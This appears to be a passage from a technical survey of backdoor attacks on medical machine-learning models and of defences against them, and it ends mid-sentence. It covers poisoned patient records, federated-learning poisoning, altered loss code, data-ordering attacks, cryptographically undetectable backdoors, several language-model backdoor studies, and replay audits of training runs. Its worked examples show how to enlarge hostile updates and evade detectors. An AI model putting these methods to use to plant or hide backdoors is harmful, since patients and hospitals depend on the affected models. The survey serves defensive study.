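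Saliency maps may also help a buyer find a backdoor before an attacker uses it. On a clean slice with a real tumour, the backdoored network's map still showed some saliency in the empty background, which Nikulins and colleagues interpret as a check for the trigger. A buyer could look for the same pattern without having a triggered image. But the paper shows no map from a network trained without a backdoor, and such a network might produce the same pattern.

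### Gaps in patient records

Models that predict a patient's risk often use tables of blood pressure, heart rate and other measurements. An attacker who changes these values has to keep them believable, since a pulse of 400, for example, would stand out. In *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021) made small changes that kept the data statistically similar to the original. They poisoned less than 5 per cent of the records, and their attack had an average success rate of 97 per cent against three types of model.

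Joe, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, used patterns of missing values as the backdoor trigger. They worked with MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive care records from one Boston hospital. The models use 17 measurements from the first 48 hours to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. Staff don't take every measurement every hour, so on average 57 per cent of the values are missing.

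Software usually fills each gap in a patient's record with the previous value and keeps a separate table, the mask, that shows which values are real. If a nurse records a heart rate of 80 at hour 1, nothing at hour 2 and 90 at hour 3, the model receives 80, 80 and 90, with a mask of 1, 0 and 1. The mask is useful because doctors order more tests for patients they are worried about, but a model can also learn to treat it as a trigger.

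The mask has 816 cells, one for each of 17 measurements in each of 48 hours. The researchers generated a realistic pattern of gaps, applied it to some of the training records and reversed those records' labels. Against the simplest of four models, the attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time with 0.4 per cent of the training records poisoned, whereas the 2021 attack had needed to poison 3 per cent. The researchers could also limit the backdoor to patients who weighed more than 80 kilograms by adding the same pattern to lighter patients' records without changing the labels.

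Low levels of poisoning barely changed performance on clean records. The researchers measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare outcomes. Precision is the share of flagged patients who die, and recall is another name for sensitivity. At 2 per cent poisoning, the area fell by about 0.01 on average. At 5 per cent, it fell further when the attacker wanted dying patients classified as survivors. Only 13.5 per cent of the training patients had died, so relabelling that many as survivors left the model with too few correct examples of death.

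Joe and colleagues compared the false masks with real ones and concluded that a person would be unlikely to notice the false ones. A computer search for repeated masks might find the poisoned records, because all of those in a run share one mask, and the masks of two unpoisoned records should rarely match in all 816 cells. The researchers don't report trying this. A developer can also leave the mask out of the model, which they acknowledge may weaken the attack, though it may also make the model less accurate.

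Triggering the backdoor by hand for a real patient would be awkward. A nurse can skip a measurement, but reproducing a particular pattern over two days means deleting some entries and inventing others. Someone who controls the software between the patient record and the model could do this automatically. Attackers can also use free text, and *BadCLM* (2024) demonstrates a backdoor in language models that read health records.

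### One hostile hospital in a shared project

In federated learning, a central server sends the current model $G$ to each hospital. Hospital $i$ trains it on its own patients, producing a local model $L_i$, and returns the update $U_i=L_i-G$. The server then averages the updates from all $n$ hospitals:

$$G_{\text{new}}=G+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}U_i$$

The process repeats for many rounds. Nobody outside a hospital sees its training data, so no outsider can search it for triggers or wrong labels.

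Averaging offers some protection at first. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) notes that it cancels most of what one attacker contributes and that the shared model soon forgets the backdoor. The attacker's answer is to send a much larger update. Let $X$ be the backdoored model that the attacker wants everybody to have. If the hostile hospital sends $n(X-G)$, the formula becomes

$$G_{\text{new}}=X+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{honest}}U_i$$

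Late in training, the honest hospitals' updates are small, so the combined model is close to the attacker's model, $X$, after a single round.

Suppose five hospitals are training a model, and one of its weights is 2.00. Four honest hospitals send updates of 0.02, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.20. The fifth wants the weight to be 3.00.

| Update from the fifth hospital | Average update | New weight with the average | Median update | New weight with the median |
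|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (honest) | 0.10 | 2.10 | 0.10 | 2.10 |
| 1.00 (hostile, not enlarged) | 0.28 | 2.28 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| 5.00 (hostile, enlarged five times) | 1.08 | 3.08 | 0.12 | 2.12 |

Many projects give hospitals with more patients greater weight in the average, so a hostile hospital could gain influence by exaggerating its number of patients.

Federated backdoors have also worked on medical images. *Federated Learning Backdoor Attack Based on Frequency Domain Injection*, a 2024 paper, describes an attack that used a frequency trigger similar to Feng and colleagues' on three image collections, including the same public skin-lesion set. The attack succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time, whether the participants had similar or different mixes of images. Accuracy on the skin images was above 70 per cent both with and without the attack.

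Jin and Li (2022), in *Backdoor Attack is A Devil in Federated GAN-based Medical Image Synthesis*, attacked a federated system that generates artificial medical images for research. A trigger smaller than 0.5 per cent of the image corrupted the generator. Researchers who trained other models on its output would pass the corruption on to those models. Jin and Li propose detecting malicious participants and constraining training at each hospital, and report that the two defences together made image generation robust.

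A hostile hospital can add the trigger to its own scans, but using the backdoor to harm patients elsewhere requires an accomplice at another hospital or a trigger that occurs there naturally. Sabotaging the shared model as a whole is easier because it needs no trigger.

### Replacing the average

The median does not depend on how extreme an outlier is, so raising the hostile update from 1.00 to 5.00 in the table did not change the new weight. But the attacker, the fifth hospital, can still set the median anywhere from 0.06 to 0.12 by choosing which number to send. Shifting millions of weights this way, round after round, may be enough to install a backdoor. In *BackFed* (2025), a standard set of tests for federated backdoors, neither the median nor the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging, effectively stopped attackers who took part repeatedly. None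 of the tested methods of combining updates reliably stopped attacks that adapted the trigger during training.

Raggio and colleagues compared the average and the median on medical data, but they tested sabotage rather than a backdoor. Four centres with 79 patients in total trained a model to turn a brain MRI into an artificial CT scan, which doctors can use to plan radiotherapy without a separate CT. One centre's images contained random noise. With heavy noise, averaging made the shared model useless, while the median restored nearly normal results in most cases, though some combinations of centres still did considerably worse. With light noise, the median had no consistent advantage, because a slightly corrupted centre looks much like an honest one with a different scanner. A dose plan based on a subtly wrong artificial CT could harm a patient without anyone noticing the cause.

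In each round, Krum keeps only the update that is closest to the others. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), a non-medical study, a backdoor among four participants succeeded 94.9 per cent of the time with averaging, 49.8 per cent with the median and 6.4 per cent with Krum. The ordinary error figures looked nearly normal in every case. Krum's results varied a lot between runs when the attacker aimed for general damage instead of a backdoor. Krum also discards the other participants' work in each round, and it might never pick the update from a children's hospital in a group of general hospitals.

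*Suppressing Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Medical Imaging* (2022) tests a defence that measures the distances between participants' updates and reduces the influence of outliers. It reports good protection on two imaging datasets. *DISBELIEVE* (2023) shows on three public medical datasets that distance-based defences fail if the attacker keeps the malicious update within the normal range of distances between participants' updates.

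### When privacy hides the attacker

All these defences require the server to see each hospital's update, and hospitals have good reason to object because an update can reveal a lot about their patients. Raggio and colleagues used membership inference to test whether updates revealed which patients' scans had been used in training, and achieved an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. This was close to a worst case, since the attacker already had the patient's MRI and CT scans.

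Secure aggregation prevents the server from reading individual updates. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If the first two hospitals in the example choose 7.00, the server receives 7.02 and −6.94 instead of 0.02 and 0.06. The sum is still 0.08, so the average is unchanged. With this protection, the AUROC in Raggio and colleagues' test fell to between 0.23 and 0.56. They describe this as near random, but random guessing would give 0.5, and an attacker who could rely on a score of 0.23 could reverse the ranking to get 0.77.

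The same protection hides the hostile hospital, whose update of 5.00 looks like another random number. The server therefore cannot calculate the median of the updates or measure the distances between them, but it still receives the poisoned average. Raggio and colleagues note that secure aggregation does not prevent poisoning and that robust aggregation does not protect privacy.

*FLAME* (2021) filters out suspicious updates while keeping each one private. It uses secure multi-party computation, which lets several computers calculate together without any of them seeing the inputs. The hospitals have to trust the computers' operators not to pool the data they hold, and the filter can still wrongly flag an unusual hospital as hostile.

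## Attacks on training code, data order and random numbers, 2020 to 2026

Even if the company with the pneumonia classifier compares all 35,000 training X-rays with the hospitals' archives and radiologists confirm every label, the model can still have a backdoor. An attacker who controls the training code, the order of the images or the random numbers can add one without changing the records. Abbasi and colleagues note that tampering with a model's weights may leave no clear trace in the training data. Song and colleagues had already used malicious training code to store records in a model, and later researchers used similar access to change a model's answers.

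### Loss code that creates its own poisoned images

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, studied an attacker who changes only the code that calculates the loss, for example in a public software library. They call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model.

During training, the altered code copies some of the clean images in a batch, adds the trigger to the copies and gives them the attacker's label. It then returns a mixture of losses in place of the ordinary one:

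$$L_{\text{total}}=\alpha_0L_{\text{clean}}+\alpha_1L_{\text{triggered}}+\alpha_2L_{\text{evasion}}$$

The last term is optional and helps hide the backdoor from a particular detector. The best values of $\alpha$ depend on the data and the model, so the code computes them during training. The poisoned images exist only briefly in the computer's memory, and the stored dataset stays clean.

The final loss can look normal too. A clean pneumonia X-ray with a score of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. A triggered copy has the same loss once the network has learned to score it 0.1, so an equally weighted average of the two losses is also 0.11.

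Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried the attack on several tasks, including ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories:

| Main task | Trigger | Accuracy without the backdoor | Accuracy with it | Success on the backdoor task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, trained from scratch | Nine pixels | 65.3% | 65.3% | 99% |
| ImageNet, adapted from a pretrained model | One pixel | 69.1% | 68.9% | 99% |
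| ImageNet, adapted from a pretrained model | A toy in the scene | 69.1% | 68.7% | 99% |
| Counting faces | One pixel | 87.3% | 86.9% | 62% |
| Judging film reviews | A director's name | 91.4% | 91.3% | 98% |

In the first three rows, the network labelled any image containing the trigger as "hen". The face-counting network switched to identifying four chosen people. In the last row, the network classified reviews as positive if they mentioned the film director Ed Wood. That attacker doesn't have to alter any input after release, because other people will write the name anyway.

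Spectral signatures and activation clustering look for poisoned examples in the training set, but this attack doesn't put any there. Comparing the network with a second one trained on the same clean data doesn't help if the same code trains both, since both will have the backdoor. The researchers also claim that the attack can evade any known defence, but they report experiments on only three. With the evasion term, the smallest pattern that Neural Cleanse found was larger than in a network without a backdoor, and heat maps no longer highlighted the trigger. These changes lowered accuracy by 0.9 and 0.3 percentage points. A third defence, which limits the influence of unusual examples on the weights, also failed, because the altered code can add the backdoor loss to every batch.

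The attack is easier to find in the code. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say that inspecting the code can reveal it, but the automatic tests in the three most popular code collections they examined checked only the shape of the loss (how many numbers it contains), not its value. Extra computing time is a weaker clue. The attacker can reduce it by altering only a tenth of the batches and half the images in each, which for the X-ray classifier would mean about 1,750 triggered images per pass through the training set. A developer would notice the delay only if they knew how long training should take on the same machine without the attack.

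As a defence, the researchers propose recording the computational graph, the chain of calculations that leads from an image to its loss. The extra losses add branches to this graph. An expert checks and signs a version without these branches, and the training software compares the current graph with the signed one at every step. The defence assumes that the attacker can change the loss code but not the signed graph or the comparison software.

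### Changing the order of genuine images

Even if nobody has tampered with the loss code, the result of training depends on the order of the images. Suppose a weight starts at 5, one image pulls it towards 0 and another towards 10, and each step moves it halfway. If the image pulling towards 0 comes first, the weight goes to 2.5 and then 6.25. In the other order, it goes to 7.5 and then 3.75. Developers normally shuffle images at random so that these effects tend to cancel out over many steps.

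In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) attacked stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training loop with random batches, by replacing the random order of the training images with a harmful one. The attacker's code could sit in the operating system, the storage system or the software that selects the batches. It trains a separate small network on the images passing through, uses it to estimate how difficult each image is, and sorts the images accordingly.

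The next table shows the most damaging order for each kind of change, using batches of 32 images. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories.

| What the attacker changed | CIFAR-10, training accuracy | CIFAR-10, test accuracy | CIFAR-100, training accuracy | CIFAR-100, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.5% | 90.5% | 100.0% | 75.6% |
| The order of the batches | 99.6% | 78.2% | 100.0% | 51.5% |
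| Which images shared a batch | 17.4% | 26.1% | 99.8% | 18.0% |

Changing the order of the batches is a form of deliberate overfitting. On CIFAR-10, it widened the generalisation gap from 5 to 21 percentage points, although every image and label was genuine and the network saw each image once per pass. The effect depends on the task, and on a collection of news articles the same change moved test accuracy by less than one point. An ordinary held-out test would expose the damage.

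Planting a backdoor takes more than a new order. Each step adds up the effects of all the images in a batch, and different batches can have nearly the same total effect, just as 3 + 7 and 4 + 6 both make 10. The attacker works out how a batch of triggered images would change the weights, then searches for genuine images whose combined effect is similar:

$$\nabla L(\text{chosen genuine images})\approx\nabla L(\text{triggered images})$$

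Here $\nabla L$ is the list of slopes that the training loop uses to adjust the weights. The network never trains on an image with the trigger, but the attacker has to choose particular images and may repeat some or leave others out. A trustworthy log of the images in each batch could therefore reveal something unusual, but a simple count would not reveal a change in order alone.

Results varied widely with the trigger. When the attacker could use the network being trained, a pattern spread over the whole image sent 91 per cent of test images to the target class, with a standard deviation of 13 points between target classes. Without that access, the best result was 68 per cent, with a standard deviation of 19 points. A trigger of nine white lines reached 34 per cent with access and 18 per cent without, compared with about 10 per cent by chance. Poisoning the images directly gave almost 100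 per cent. Shumailov and colleagues did not test medical images, and their results give little reason to think that the method could plant a small, reliable trigger in an X-ray model. They concluded that developers should be able to show the source of the randomness used to select their batches.

### Testing by queries

Both attacks might leave traces in the finished model that a better detector could find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether an attacker could rule this out. They distinguish between testers with black-box access, who can only submit inputs and read the answers, and testers with white-box access, who also have the weights. Hiding a backdoor from white-box testers is harder because they can do everything black-box testers can and more (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random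 Fourier Features*, 2026).

An attacker can use digital signatures to give any model a backdoor that a tester limited to queries cannot feasibly detect. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The backdoored model checks whether one part of an input is a valid signature for another part. If it is, the model changes its answer. Otherwise the model behaves exactly as before. In an X-ray, the signature could be in the last binary digit of some of the pixels.

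If one ordinary X-ray in $2^{128}$ passed the check by chance, a test set would need about $10^{39}$ X-rays to have a 95 per cent chance of including one. A cleverer search doesn't help either, because finding any input on which the two models differ would mean forging a signature. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

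Someone who opens the file may still see the part of the network that checks signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a version for image classification that runs alongside the original network, and notes that decoding the backdoor takes considerable extra computation. A hospital with the weights and a description of the intended design could therefore look for parts that the design does not include.

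### Random numbers with a hidden pattern

To hide a backdoor from someone who has the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues used a much simpler model, called random Fourier features:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\right)$$

The sign of the sum is the model's yes-or-no answer. The values $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random and fixed, and training sets only the weights $w_i$. The attacker runs this procedure correctly on the correct data but draws the random values from a distribution with a hidden pattern. This pattern means that adding a secret key to any input shifts the number in each inner bracket by almost exactly a half, or a half plus a whole number, which reverses the sign of the cosine.

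An invented model with three features shows the effect:

| Weight | Number in the bracket | Cosine | Number after adding the key | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 2.60 | −0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | −0.31 | −1.20 | 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.45 | −0.95 |

The weighted sum changes from 1.03 to −1.03, so the answer flips. This works whatever weights the training produces.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can distinguish these values from truly random ones unless it can also solve continuous learning with errors. That problem is at least as hard as certain problems about high-dimensional grids of points, on which cryptographers base encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A second construction hides a backdoor in a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero. It relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA,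 the problem of finding a direction, involving only a few coordinates, in which random data vary slightly more than expected. The spectral signatures defence also searches for directions of high variance, but it would fail here unless sparse PCA turned out to be easy.

A customer could receive a model with this backdoor even if the trainer proved that it had used the agreed code and data. Repeating the run with the trainer's random values would also reproduce the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, the trainer could prove it drew them honestly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them together.

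If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient test can be guaranteed to find every backdoor in every finished model. Practical attacks on medical networks may still be detectable. The proofs for white-box access cover only two kinds of network, both with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights, whereas a typical X-ray classifier has many layers and training adjusts all of them. The medical backdoors described earlier came mostly from poisoned data and were not proven undetectable. The proofs also apply only to the finished model, so altered code or a log showing that someone replaced the random number generator could still reveal an attack.

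### Moving towards practical networks in 2026

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the random Fourier features construction, someone without the key can efficiently find changes to an input that work even better than those made with the key. Although the backdoor is undetectable, it therefore gives its owner no special power.

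They extend the idea to deep networks and again alter only the random numbers in the first layer. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could tell the backdoored model from an honest one only slightly better than by guessing, and that advantage shrinks as the first layer compresses its input more. Such a tester could find the secret, but this would not reliably expose the backdoor, because honest networks of this kind contain similar secrets. Nobody can feasibly find the secrets in an honest network, but the malicious trainer builds the backdoored one around a secret they already know.

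The result applies only if the inputs are whole numbers, the first layer is random and stays fixed, and the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. Unlike the backdoors in earlier sections, this one leaves the network's output almost the same when the secret is added to an image, even though the image changes substantially. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated this on small pictures of ankle boots. An attacker who wanted a pneumonia X-ray classified as clear would need a different kind of backdoor.

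Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, attacked networks more like those that hospitals might download. They started with ordinary pretrained image classifiers, added a faint pattern to some of the weights in the final layers, and covered it with random noise. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 93.5 to 99.6 per cent of the time on three types of network. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12, where guessing scores 0. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced the attack's success only in some cases.

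Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a drop near the top of that range could make a buyer suspicious. The proof compares the backdoored network with a copy of the original with noise added to its weights, not with the original itself. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this is fair because, under certain conditions, the noisy copy produces the same outputs as the original, so a detector should accept it. The guarantee matters when the buyer has nothing to compare the file with, since a hospital that has a trusted hash of the original file can detect the change immediately.

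Other researchers have planted backdoors in much more general networks using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program to hide its inner workings. The method is far too slow for practical use. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), which also tries to backdoor modern classifiers, notes that the 2022 work left open whether white-box undetectability was possible for models in general.

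### Why wrong labels offer less protection to the attacker

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only mislabel data cannot get the same cryptographic protection. The backdoor works only if the model learns, through ordinary training, the rule that separates triggered inputs from clean ones. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

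Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights each. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. Both stayed at chance when the trigger depended on a secret that made the rule cryptographically hard to learn.

Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing a trigger, not discovering that a model has one. The defender must have examples correctly marked as triggered or clean, and a hospital that has never seen an attack will have no triggered ones. The result also doesn't cover attackers who choose the random numbers, write the weights directly or design the poisoned inputs around a secret key, so the strongest methods of hiding a backdoor require more access than mislabelling a dataset does.

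### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A hospital that can't rule out a backdoor might try to disable one by fine-tuning the model. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that a malicious trainer can prevent this by rebuilding any neural network so that it gives the same answers but doesn't change at all with further training. The new network is of similar size and needs only one more layer. However, a hospital would easily notice that fine-tuning had no effect, and the alarm Li and colleagues proposed for weights that fail to change during extra training would detect the problem.

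The 2022 paper also considers adding random noise to an input several times and averaging the model's answers. This can disable a trigger that makes only a small change to the input, but the noise must be larger than that change, and too much noise makes the model less accurate. An attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger.

The later *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) adds that an attacker may corrupt the model's answers for every input near a chosen target, so that averaging nearby answers gives the attacker's answer. It describes a better approach that removes the backdoor's effect without having to detect the backdoor. The defender queries the model on random inputs from across the population and uses known relationships between the correct answers to work out the correct answer for the input in question.

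For example, suppose the correct dose of a drug is 2 milligrams per kilogram, but a backdoored model gives a dose of 0 for a patient who weighs 70 kilograms. The defender asks about pairs of other weights that average 70 and takes the average of each pair of answers. Suppose the attacker has also corrupted the answer for 62 kilograms:

| Weights submitted | Model's answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
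| 50 kg and 90 kg | 100 mg and 180 mg | 140 mg |
| 62 kg and 78 kg | 0 mg and 156 mg | 78 mg |
| 41 kg and 99 kg | 82 mg and 198 mg | 140 mg |

The median is 140 milligrams, the correct dose, and the defender found it without working out which answers were corrupt. The real procedures are more complicated, because a patient has many measurements and every submitted input must look like a typical member of the population. These procedures need only the model's answers, so they also work against backdoors that no inspection of the weights could find.

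The defender needs to know what kind of rule governs the correct answers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove their 2024 results for answers close to a linear or polynomial formula, and for a class of yes-or-no rules that includes shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs. The method guarantees good average accuracy and essentially the same answers whether or not the model had a backdoor, but not the right answer for every patient. It might suit a simple risk score based on a few measurements. Nobody has a comparable formula for diagnosing pneumonia from the pixels of an X-ray, and averaging two patients' X-rays does not produce an image whose diagnosis is the average of theirs.

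## Repeating a training run to check it, 2021 to 2026

A hospital that cannot find a backdoor in a finished model can ask how the company made it. In a reproducibility check, an auditor repeats all or part of a training run from the recorded inputs and compares the result with the released model. If the auditor repeats the whole run and every weight matches, then those inputs produce that model, and nobody trained on extra images or swapped in another file at the end, but the match does not show whether the inputs were clean.

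In the FDA's draft guidance, "reproducibility" means close agreement between measurements, not training runs, under different conditions chosen in advance, such as a different operator and device. "Repeatability" means close agreement between measurements taken under the same conditions. If a nurse photographs the same mole three times and a skin cancer model returns scores of 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82, the standard deviation is 0.02, or 2.5 per cent of the average. A backdoored model can easily pass a study like this, because its scores can be as consistent as a clean model's and the study does not compare them with the patient's real diagnosis.

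### What an exact repeat needs

For the company with the pneumonia classifier, the record would have to cover at least the following:

| Recorded input | Why the repeat fails without it |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the images and labels | Removing one duplicate shifts every batch after it |
| Training code and settings | A different learning rate changes every step |
| Versions of all libraries | An update can change how a function calculates or rounds |
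| Pretrained weights | Training starts from a different place |
| Random seeds | The crops, rotations and new weights all change |
| Order of the images | Ordinary loading software may change the order when the number of processors changes |
| Type of processor | Sums round differently |

An auditor who restarts a run from a mid-run checkpoint needs both the saved weights and the optimiser's saved state, because most training code uses an optimiser that moves each weight according to recent slopes as well as the current one. Suppose the optimiser keeps 90 per cent of a running total, adds the current slope, and lowers the weight by a tenth of the new total. If the weight is 2.00, the total is 5.0 and the slope is 1.0, the new total is 5.5 and the new weight is 1.45. An auditor who restored the weight but started the total at zero would get 1.90 and might wrongly accuse the company of cheating.

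*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for checking a company that fine-tunes a language model for a client. Each checkpoint includes the optimiser's state, the step count, the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the position in the training data.

### Why two graphics processors produce different weights

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after nearly every calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

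A graphics processor splits long sums among thousands of threads that run at the same time. *Verde* (2025) explains that differences between processors, such as the number of cores and the amount of memory, add to the discrepancies between runs. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), a report from the computing company Gensyn, describes other causes. Some processors round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, while others round twice. Random number generators from different manufacturers can also produce different numbers from the same seed.

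Each difference is tiny, but the differences build up because every training step starts from the weights the last one produced. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) used the same software, seed and deterministic settings on three types of NVIDIA processor and still got different models. They note that such models can have similar accuracy but make very different predictions. A mismatch between two types of processor is therefore not evidence of tampering unless the check controls for the hardware.

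### Making the results match

The simplest solution is for the auditor to use the same type of processor and the same software, with settings that force a fixed order of calculation. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 training steps on language models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every result matched to the last bit. They trained only a small set of added weights and left the rest fixed, a common way to fine-tune large models. The fixed order of calculation and the record-keeping together made training a 7-billion-weight model 13 to 50 per cent slower, with the largest slowdown on the longest texts.

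Srivastava and colleagues designed a method to let the auditor use a different type of processor from the trainer's. Both sides calculate with more digits than they need and then round, which removes most of the differences between their results. Values close to a rounding boundary can still round differently. For example, if both sides round to whole numbers and the trainer's processor gets 2.5001 while the auditor's gets 2.4999, the trainer rounds up to 3 and the auditor rounds down to 2. The trainer therefore records in a log that this value was rounded up, and the auditor follows the log.

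The log must leave out values that are already close to a whole number. If the trainer gets 3.0001 and logs that it was rounded down, an auditor who gets 2.9999 and follows the log would round down to 2 instead of 3. A threshold determines which roundings to record. The method reproduced training exactly across the three processor types for ResNet-50, an image network with 23 million weights, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million.

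Gensyn fixes the order of every calculation in advance, using a library called RepOps that gives identical results on NVIDIA and Apple graphics processors and on ordinary processors. It trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights this way and released the data, checkpoints and software so that anybody can replay any step. The run took 29.5 days on 48 graphics processors. Donaghy and colleagues estimate that reproducibility made training about five times as expensive as with ordinary optimised software. To limit the slowdown, they used lower-precision numbers for much of the arithmetic, and the model's final loss was about 0.2 higher than in an ordinary run with the same design and data.

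In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) make the auditor's computer imitate the trainer's, without changing the trainer's software. They worked out how several generations of NVIDIA processors round and order their sums, and reproduced their matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. Matrix multiplication is the largest part of most training runs, but a full repeat has to match the other calculations too.

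| Method | What the auditor can use | Largest model | Cost to the trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic settings | Same processor type and software | 14 billion weights, fine-tuning only | 13–50% more time, measured at 7 billion weights |
| Rounding log | Another type of NVIDIA processor | 117 million weights | More precise arithmetic and a stored log |
| Fixed order for every calculation | Many types of processor | 1.6 billion weights | About five times ordinary training |

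If the two sides' results still differ, they need to find where the runs began to differ. In the procedure that Srivastava and colleagues adapted, each side computes a hash of every checkpoint and combines the hashes in a tree whose top hash covers the whole run. If the top hashes differ, the two sides work down the tree to find two consecutive checkpoints, the first of which matches and the second of which doesn't. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons. A judge then has to rerun only the training between those two checkpoints, and this rerun also protects an honest trainer from a false accusation.

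### Proof-of-learning and its breaks

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a check that tolerates small hardware differences. The trainer saves checkpoints during the run and records which images it used between them. An auditor picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, trains from the earlier one on the recorded images, and measures how far the result is from the later one. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the condition that every segment of a valid record must meet:

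$$d\big(W_{i+1},\;g(W_i,x_i)\big)\le\varepsilon$$

$W_i$ and $W_{i+1}$ are the recorded weights at the start and end of the segment, $x_i$ is the data used in it, and $g$ is the training procedure. The distance $d$ between the weights from the repeated run and the recorded weights $W_{i+1}$ must not exceed the tolerance $\varepsilon$.

Jia and colleagues mainly wanted to settle disputes about who had trained a model. A thief who steals the finished weights has no record of the training steps that produced them. Jia and colleagues argue that inventing this record by working backwards from the weights takes at least as much computation as training the model. The attacker in this scenario wants to avoid that computation. But someone who trains a model in the normal way on poisoned images has done all the computation, and has a valid record of training a model with a backdoor.

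The method was also easier to cheat than its inventors had hoped. Srivastava and colleagues cite several papers showing that attackers can forge the records, and attribute this weakness to the errors that hardware differences introduce. Several of the inventors co-wrote one of those papers, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022).

A tolerance makes forgery possible. As a simplified example, suppose a thief wants to show how a weight went from 0 to its final value of 10, and the auditor accepts differences of up to 0.01. The thief invents 2,000 checkpoints, each 0.005 above the last, and claims a learning rate so low that a real training step would move the weight by less than 0.005. Every replay then ends within 0.01 of the next invented checkpoint, whatever the training images were. An auditor would probably question such a low learning rate, but other forgeries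 may be less obvious.

Tolerance also helps an attacker who wants to change a model gradually. A shift of 0.01 in each of 100 segments can add up to 1.0 without failing any check. Xia and colleagues require exact matches for this reason. Exact matching also saves storage, because the auditor can compare hashes instead of full sets of weights. Srivastava and colleagues estimate that proof-of-learning would need more than 140 times as much storage as their method to reach a low error rate.

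### Checking which data the trainer used

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "proof-of-training-data" as any procedure that lets a trainer convince someone else which data produced a set of weights. One of the paper's tools makes the trainer commit to a random seed beforehand, so they can't try many seeds and keep a convenient one. This also limits the attacks on data order and random numbers.

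Another tool uses a mild form of overfitting that happens in normal training. A network tends to do slightly better on images it has just seen, and the advantage fades as it trains on others. In an invented example, the company says it trained on a certain 1,000 X-rays just before saving a checkpoint. The average loss on those images is 0.30 at that checkpoint and 0.34 before and after, while the loss on other images barely changes. The temporary dip supports the company's account. Without it, the auditor would have reason to doubt that the network trained on those images at that point.

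Choi and colleagues report that their checks caught a wide variety of attacks, including all those then known against proof-of-learning. Srivastava and colleagues object that the method applies only to supervised learning, in which every example has a label, and that networks may not always overfit temporarily. The first objection does not affect the X-ray classifier, which learns from labelled images. A more serious problem for medical models is that a backdoor needs only a small number of images, so proof-of-training-data could miss it, according to Donaghy and colleagues. An auditor might confirm that the company used all 35,000 recorded X-rays but miss another 200 that it did not record.

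### Replaying a random sample

Repeating a whole run costs the auditor about as much as the original training, so most proposals replay only part of it. Suppose the company's run has 100 segments of equal length, someone has altered 5, and the auditor replays 20 chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one altered segment is

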